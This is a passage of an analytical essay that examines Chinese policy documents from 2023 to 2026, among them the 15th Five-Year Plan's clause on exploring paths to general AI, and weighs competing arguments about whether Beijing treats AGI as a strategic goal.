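In August 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) invited bids for work in four "future industries": the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI. MIIT and six other state bodies returned to the subject in the *Implementation Opinions of Seven Ministries* (2024), dated 18 January. It sets out six directions, from manufacturing to health, and ten "iconic products" for industry to develop. The products include humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and the metaverse is mentioned in passages on factories, health care and consumer devices, but general AI is not among the six directions or the ten products.

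The ministries came closest to the term when they called for industrial devices that suit "the trend toward general intelligence" (通用智能). They also asked for very large computing centres to train large models, and for progress in brain-inspired and swarm intelligence. They kept much of what MIIT had put under general AI in 2023 but dropped the name without giving a reason. Chinese companies were already selling large models by early 2024, so officials may have stopped thinking of them as an industry of the future. If so, MIIT had probably meant little more than large models by "general AI".

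In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, Xi's first on the subject since 2018. Chan notes that Xi stressed the strategic importance of AI but did not mention AGI. The Jamestown Foundation holds that AGI has become central to Chinese strategy, but the term does not appear in the long passages it quotes from the official account either. Xi asked for advances in basic theory and for AI software and hardware under China's own control. Leaders normally repeat a settled formulation word for word, so his omission suggests that "attach importance to developing general AI" had not become one they use whenever they discuss AI.

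The State Council (2025) completed its AI+ opinions on 21 August and released them five days later. Under the opinions, AI should be deeply integrated with six fields by 2027 (science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation), and adoption of new devices, AI agents and similar applications should exceed 70%. Adoption should exceed 90% by 2030, and by 2035 the State Council expects China to have entered a new stage as an "intelligent economy and intelligent society". These goals concern how widely people use AI, and none of them describes what an AI system should be able to do.

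Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in the AI+ opinions, and the many phrases Jamestown quotes from them do not include the term. The State Council also backed research along various technical paths, according to the summary accompanying CSET's translation. That wording is broad and does not specify a goal for the research.

### Cities, laboratories and a state think tank

Shanghai was more explicit. In April 2025 its economy and informatisation commission issued a notice with general AI in the title, apparently to announce the same kind of open contest for bidders that MIIT had run in 2023. According to Jamestown, the notice named five subfields: embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. The same commission had predicted in 2021 that algorithms might soon approach general intelligence, but unlike the 2025 notice, that prediction came with no research tasks.

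The five subfields are a looser collection than the "comprehensive AGI agenda" Jamestown calls them. "Scientific intelligence" usually means AI for research, which could include a system that predicts protein shapes very well but can do nothing else. Embodied and brain-inspired intelligence are closer to what AGI researchers want, but a laboratory can work on either without aiming for human-level ability. The notice is good evidence that Shanghai's officials had come to find "AGI" useful as a heading for frontier research.

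Research institutes used the term in much the same way. In 2024 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software set up a centre with AGI in its name, to study how large models work and to write software that runs on many processors at once. Chan mentions a general AI institute in Chongqing and another that had just opened at a university in Hefei. Wuhan's more ambitious project, Song-Chun Zhu's virtual society of AI agents, is also best documented in these years. It shows that Zhu's circle could persuade a city to host such a project, though national planners may not have shared its aim.

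The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, is closer to the centre of government. Chan reports that CAICT explicitly discussed AGI in its January 2026 AI research report, and cites this as evidence that official bodies are not hiding the word. He does not say how CAICT defined it. In the preface to its earlier *人工智能发展报告(2024年)* (2024), the institute wrote that advances in language models, agents and robots were moving AI into the "initial stage of general intelligence" (通用智能初始阶段). It also contrasted specialised applications, which were maturing, with the wide prospects for applying general intelligence. This usage fits general-purpose models better than AGI, because it treats general intelligence as coming in stages, the first of which was already near in 2024.

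### Twelve characters in the Five-Year Plan

The plan's chapter on AI supply covers computing power, algorithms and data. In the section on algorithms, the State Council encouraged innovation in multimodal models, agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, then added 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI"). The term appears nowhere else in the plan.

The next sentence is the best clue to what the drafters meant by general AI. It calls for "general large models" (通用大模型) and models for particular industries to develop side by side, and for companies to improve them through use. The drafters therefore had a separate name for the general-purpose models already on the market, while somebody still had to find a path to general AI. This is the first national text in which the wording itself favours a meaning beyond existing products.

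A 2023 programme from the city of Beijing supports a technical reading of the clause, in which there are several possible routes to a machine that does not yet exist. Measure 11 of that programme, on research, was headed 探索通用人工智能新路径, "explore new paths to general AI". The national clause differs by one word, "development" in place of "new", and follows a list of similar research directions, though its drafters may or may not have borrowed the phrase. The clause could instead be about business, because a Chinese official can also "explore a development path" for an existing industry, meaning a way to make it grow.

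The plan does not compare that machine with people, so the clause does not name AGI. It is still closer to AGI than the Politburo's 2023 sentence, which most of the surrounding documents applied to large models.

The verb commits officials to very little. Elsewhere in the plan the drafters used "explore" (探索) for spring and autumn school holidays, for a longer period of compulsory education and for computing facilities offshore. It allows ministries and provinces to try something and report back. Stronger verbs were available, even for technologies that remain uncertain:

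| Subject | What the plan tells officials to do |
|---|---|
| Chips, machine tools, basic software and other key technologies | Take "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs |
| Quantum computing | Develop (研制) a fault-tolerant universal quantum computer |
| Brain-inspired general intelligence | Build (构建) systems |
| General-purpose and industry-specific models | Promote (推动) their development side by side |
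| General AI | Explore (探索) development paths |
| Very large AI computing clusters | Study the case for (论证) building them |

The third row comes from the brain science item in a box on frontier research. Most of that item concerns brain diseases and how cognition works, but it ends with an instruction to build "brain-inspired general intelligence systems" (类脑通用智能系统). The AI item in the same box covers chips, software, model architectures, explainable algorithms and safety, and does not mention general AI. The brain-inspired route therefore gets a firmer verb than general AI as such, and only the brain-inspired route appears in a list of research priorities. Hannas and Chang also now have an official phrase that links brain-inspired AI to general intelligence, which the 2017 plan did not provide.

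The plan attaches no target to either phrase. Of its twenty headline indicators, the closest to AI is the digital economy's core industries' share of GDP, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. A box on infrastructure specifies half a million new base stations for advanced 5G but gives no figure for computing power.

In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a LessWrong discussion of the clause, one commenter reasonably argued that a five-year plan commits state resources in a way the 2017 plan did not, because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on it. But the argument is weak for the clause on general AI. In the final chapter, the drafters told regions and ministries to divide up responsibility for binding targets and for tasks in public services, the environment and safety, but for industrial development they asked only for a favourable policy and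 legal environment. General AI has no binding target and is not a public service, so a governor who ignored it would be unlikely to suffer.

The clause could still matter, because a ministry that wants to fund work on general AI can now cite it. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls the plan "a central orienting document for Chinese policy through 2030", and AI as a whole is among the plan's strategic priorities for science. Whether central government money reaches general AI depends on the documents that implement the plan.

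### Documents since the plan

One national AI policy of 2026 came too early to settle that question. MIIT (2026) and several other agencies posted their opinions on "AI + Manufacturing", part of the AI+ programme, on 7 January, two months before the legislature approved the Five-Year Plan. The goals in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* include choosing 1,000 companies as models for others and creating a world-leading open-source ecosystem.

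The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), issued on 31 July, is an early example of how a local government interpreted the new national plan, and it covers the same five years. It sets targets for 2030 of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the city's "intelligent economy" and more than 90% adoption of new AI devices and agents. The State Council has the same adoption goal for that year, so the city was plainly working from the AI+ opinions. Although Chongqing has an institute for general AI, which gave its officials more reason than most to build their goals around the term, they led with industry and adoption.

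The LessWrong commenter had expected more concrete policy documents within months, and Chongqing's goals hardly meet that expectation. The national special plans, which the State Council's drafters wanted ready at the same time as the main plan, will be a better test. A special plan for AI could turn "explore" into projects with deadlines and budgets, or it could repeat the clause and focus on factories.

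### The case that AGI is central

Jamestown's October 2025 article, published before the Five-Year Plan, argues that Chinese AI strategy has two inseparable parts, frontier research and wide use of AI across the economy. The party gains revenue and legitimacy from wide use, and research gives it control of the technology. A policy about applications is therefore no evidence against an AGI goal, because applications help pay for it.

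This is a sensible reply to anyone who treats applications and AGI as alternatives, but it shows only that a policy on applications is compatible with an AGI goal. Jamestown needs texts that call for AGI to show that the goal exists, and its evidence from 2025 consists of one local programme and a series of inferences.

Its account of an MIIT meeting in June 2025 is a clear example. Officials called for coordinated planning of "general large models and industry-specific large models", and Jamestown concludes that AGI "had been written into the operating system of national industrial strategy." But the officials' phrase was 通用大模型, the ordinary name for models not built for one industry. The Five-Year Plan uses the same phrase in the sentence after the one on general AI, where it treats these models as a separate subject. If the two terms meant the same thing, the drafters would have been telling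 officials to look for a path to something they were already rolling out.

The article treats the AI+ opinions similarly. The State Council wrote of "AI-native enterprises", and Jamestown adds that their operating logic is "rooted in general intelligence". The article concludes from the opinions' attention to AI agents that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark." But even an agent that orders lunch through a phone would count towards the 70% adoption goal. Elsewhere the article calls these capabilities "AGI-adjacent", which is more accurate and largely undermines its claim about a benchmark.

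Jamestown also took a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI was a certainty as a sign that the party-state considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. But Alibaba sells computing power and models, so its chief executive has commercial reasons to promise a great deal.

The article claimed that the language of AGI was moving up from local programmes to national ones. The resemblance between Beijing's measure 11 and the Five-Year Plan is stronger evidence for this than any the article could cite. Its prediction of more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents has less support. A target for agents already existed, and the Five-Year Plan sets none for computing power or capability, although it does call for a system to evaluate what models can do.

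### Chan's case against an AGI goal

Kyle Chan wrote in February 2026 that Beijing did not seem focused on AGI and that its words and actions did not support "any all-out, state-driven rush" to reach it. He put the point more strongly on 16 April in his testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), where he stated that policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful technology across many sectors. Between the two statements, a new clause in the Five-Year Plan had directed officials to explore paths to general AI. When Chan described policymakers' goals, he cited the 2017 plan and AI+ but did not address this clause. He cited the Five-Year Plan elsewhere in the testimony to show the priority of robots and chips.

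Chan gives three reasons for Beijing's attitude, one of which is doubt about the technology. Many American company heads believe that adding computing power to present methods will produce AGI soon. Chan finds less confidence in China, and no official timeline for a sudden leap in what AI can do. The Five-Year Plan is evidence for this doubt, because it includes a search for paths to AGI, which would be unnecessary if the path were obvious. But Chan overstates the contrast between the two countries. According to CAICT's 2024 report, scaling laws, the regular gains from more data and computing power, were "still effective" (依然有效), and Alibaba's chief executive is as confident as any American company head.

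Doubt about how to reach AGI is also weak evidence against its being a goal. Tan Tieniu told legislators in 2018 that general intelligence was the field's ultimate aim, but that planners should not yet build targets around it. Officials who agreed with him would write the kind of clause that appears in the 2026 plan.

Chan's next reason is that people in China do not expect the race to AGI to be winner-take-all. Some officials in Washington feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lead nobody could overturn. At a summit on AGI at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy and sometimes surpass a method once somebody has shown that it works. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, recalled that the internet began in the United States but that China soon led in consumer applications.

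If leaders think this way, they can let American companies pay for the expensive failures. But the speakers were researchers and executives, not policymakers. Xi's own language was more competitive in April 2025, when he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, in Jamestown's translation. His words need not refer to AGI. The drafters of the Five-Year Plan wrote of seizing the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's industrial applications, so the contest they describe is over putting AI to use.

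Chan's last and best-supported reason is that officials see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which makes many other things work better, rather than as a break in human history. He compares AI+ with the "Internet+" programme of 2015, which encouraged every sector to adopt the internet.

The State Council used grander language in the opening of the AI+ opinions, where it expected AI to bring a revolutionary leap in productive forces and deep changes in the relations of production. In Marxist theory, the relations of production cover who owns and controls the means of making things, so this is a claim about the whole social order. But officials use such phrases freely, and the goals that follow concern the adoption of devices.

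The assumptions behind the Five-Year Plan are better evidence of what its drafters expected from AI than its rhetoric is. They expected urban unemployment to stay below 5.5% through 2030, against 5.2% in 2025. They ordered retraining and surveys of how AI affects jobs, and they wanted AI to create employment. They also planned at least 100,000 more undergraduate places at leading universities. These plans are hard to reconcile with a belief that machines might match most human intellectual work by 2030, which is strong evidence that the drafters did not expect AGI within the plan's five years. They are weaker evidence of what the drafters hoped for in 2035 or 2040.

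Chan also infers too much from policies on applications. He counts the absence of AGI from the AI+ opinions as a sign that Beijing is not focused on it. But the State Council wrote the opinions to spread AI through the economy, so they might have left out AGI whatever the government's goals for research. Jamestown finds AGI in the same document because it mentions agents and large models. The opinions can show that the government cares a great deal about adoption, as Chan and Jamestown agree, but not whether it is focused on AGI.

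Company leaders' statements do not show how firmly national policy has adopted the term either. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Chinese developers who talk about AGI as exceptions, naming the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba. In February, Chan had found that top AI leaders talked about it "quite frequently", and also quoted or described the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* likewise treats DeepSeek as one of several companies that talk about AGI. In it, Zhang Peng of Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, says he wants to give an AI "brain" hands and feet so that it can act in the world and learn from the results. That would tie general AI to the robots that the government already supports, but officials can support robots without sharing his goal of AGI.

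### Where Chan's indicators stand

Because public statements can mislead, Chan proposed watching for three things a government racing to build AGI would do: import as many advanced American chips as it could, bring the country's computing power under central control, and stop companies from giving away their best models. In February 2026 he saw none of these.

After the United States relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, China limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. Chan's testimony in April described the results of this preference for domestic chips, which made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Huawei accounted for about half of those sales. Nvidia had held 90% or more of the market before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000.

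By Chan's test, Beijing was still not sprinting toward AGI that spring. But the test could miss a longer-term effort. Washington had cut off advanced chips once and could do so again, so a government that wanted AGI in ten years might well accept slower progress now in return for a secure supply. Chan calls the drive for chip independence "Manhattan Project-like", and it is the only crash programme in his account. He sees its purpose as self-sufficiency, and the chips would also serve hospitals and factories, but an AGI programme would need them too.

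China is developing a national network to link its data centres. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, has described it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered resources, and Chan saw no sign of the state taking over the data centres of Alibaba or Tencent. A month later, the Five-Year Plan confirmed this direction. Under the plan, the market would build and run computing facilities, and the government would buy or rent capacity. Officials would only study the case for very large clusters, although the seven ministries had written in 2024 of building very large computing centres.

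Spending also suggests that Beijing is not determined to reach AGI first. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone. Beijing set up a $138 billion venture capital fund for new technologies rather than trying to narrow that gap, and Chan names robots and other embodied AI as a key target. If Beijing approved a very large state computing cluster, that would suggest its priorities had changed.

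Official support for open models was firm in early 2026. The Five-Year Plan promises better arrangements for open-source work at home and an open-source ecosystem for the world. At the World AI Conference that summer, Xi again emphasised open source, and the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But press reports by then suggested that Beijing was considering limits on exporting its most advanced models, and Asia Society warned that the consensus for openness might be less durable than the laboratories believed.

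Even a full reversal of the policy on open models would not clearly show that the government had adopted AGI as a goal. A government might close models to stop hackers or to keep a commercial lead. Openness is also compatible with pursuing AGI, since DeepSeek releases its models openly and says its goal is AGI.
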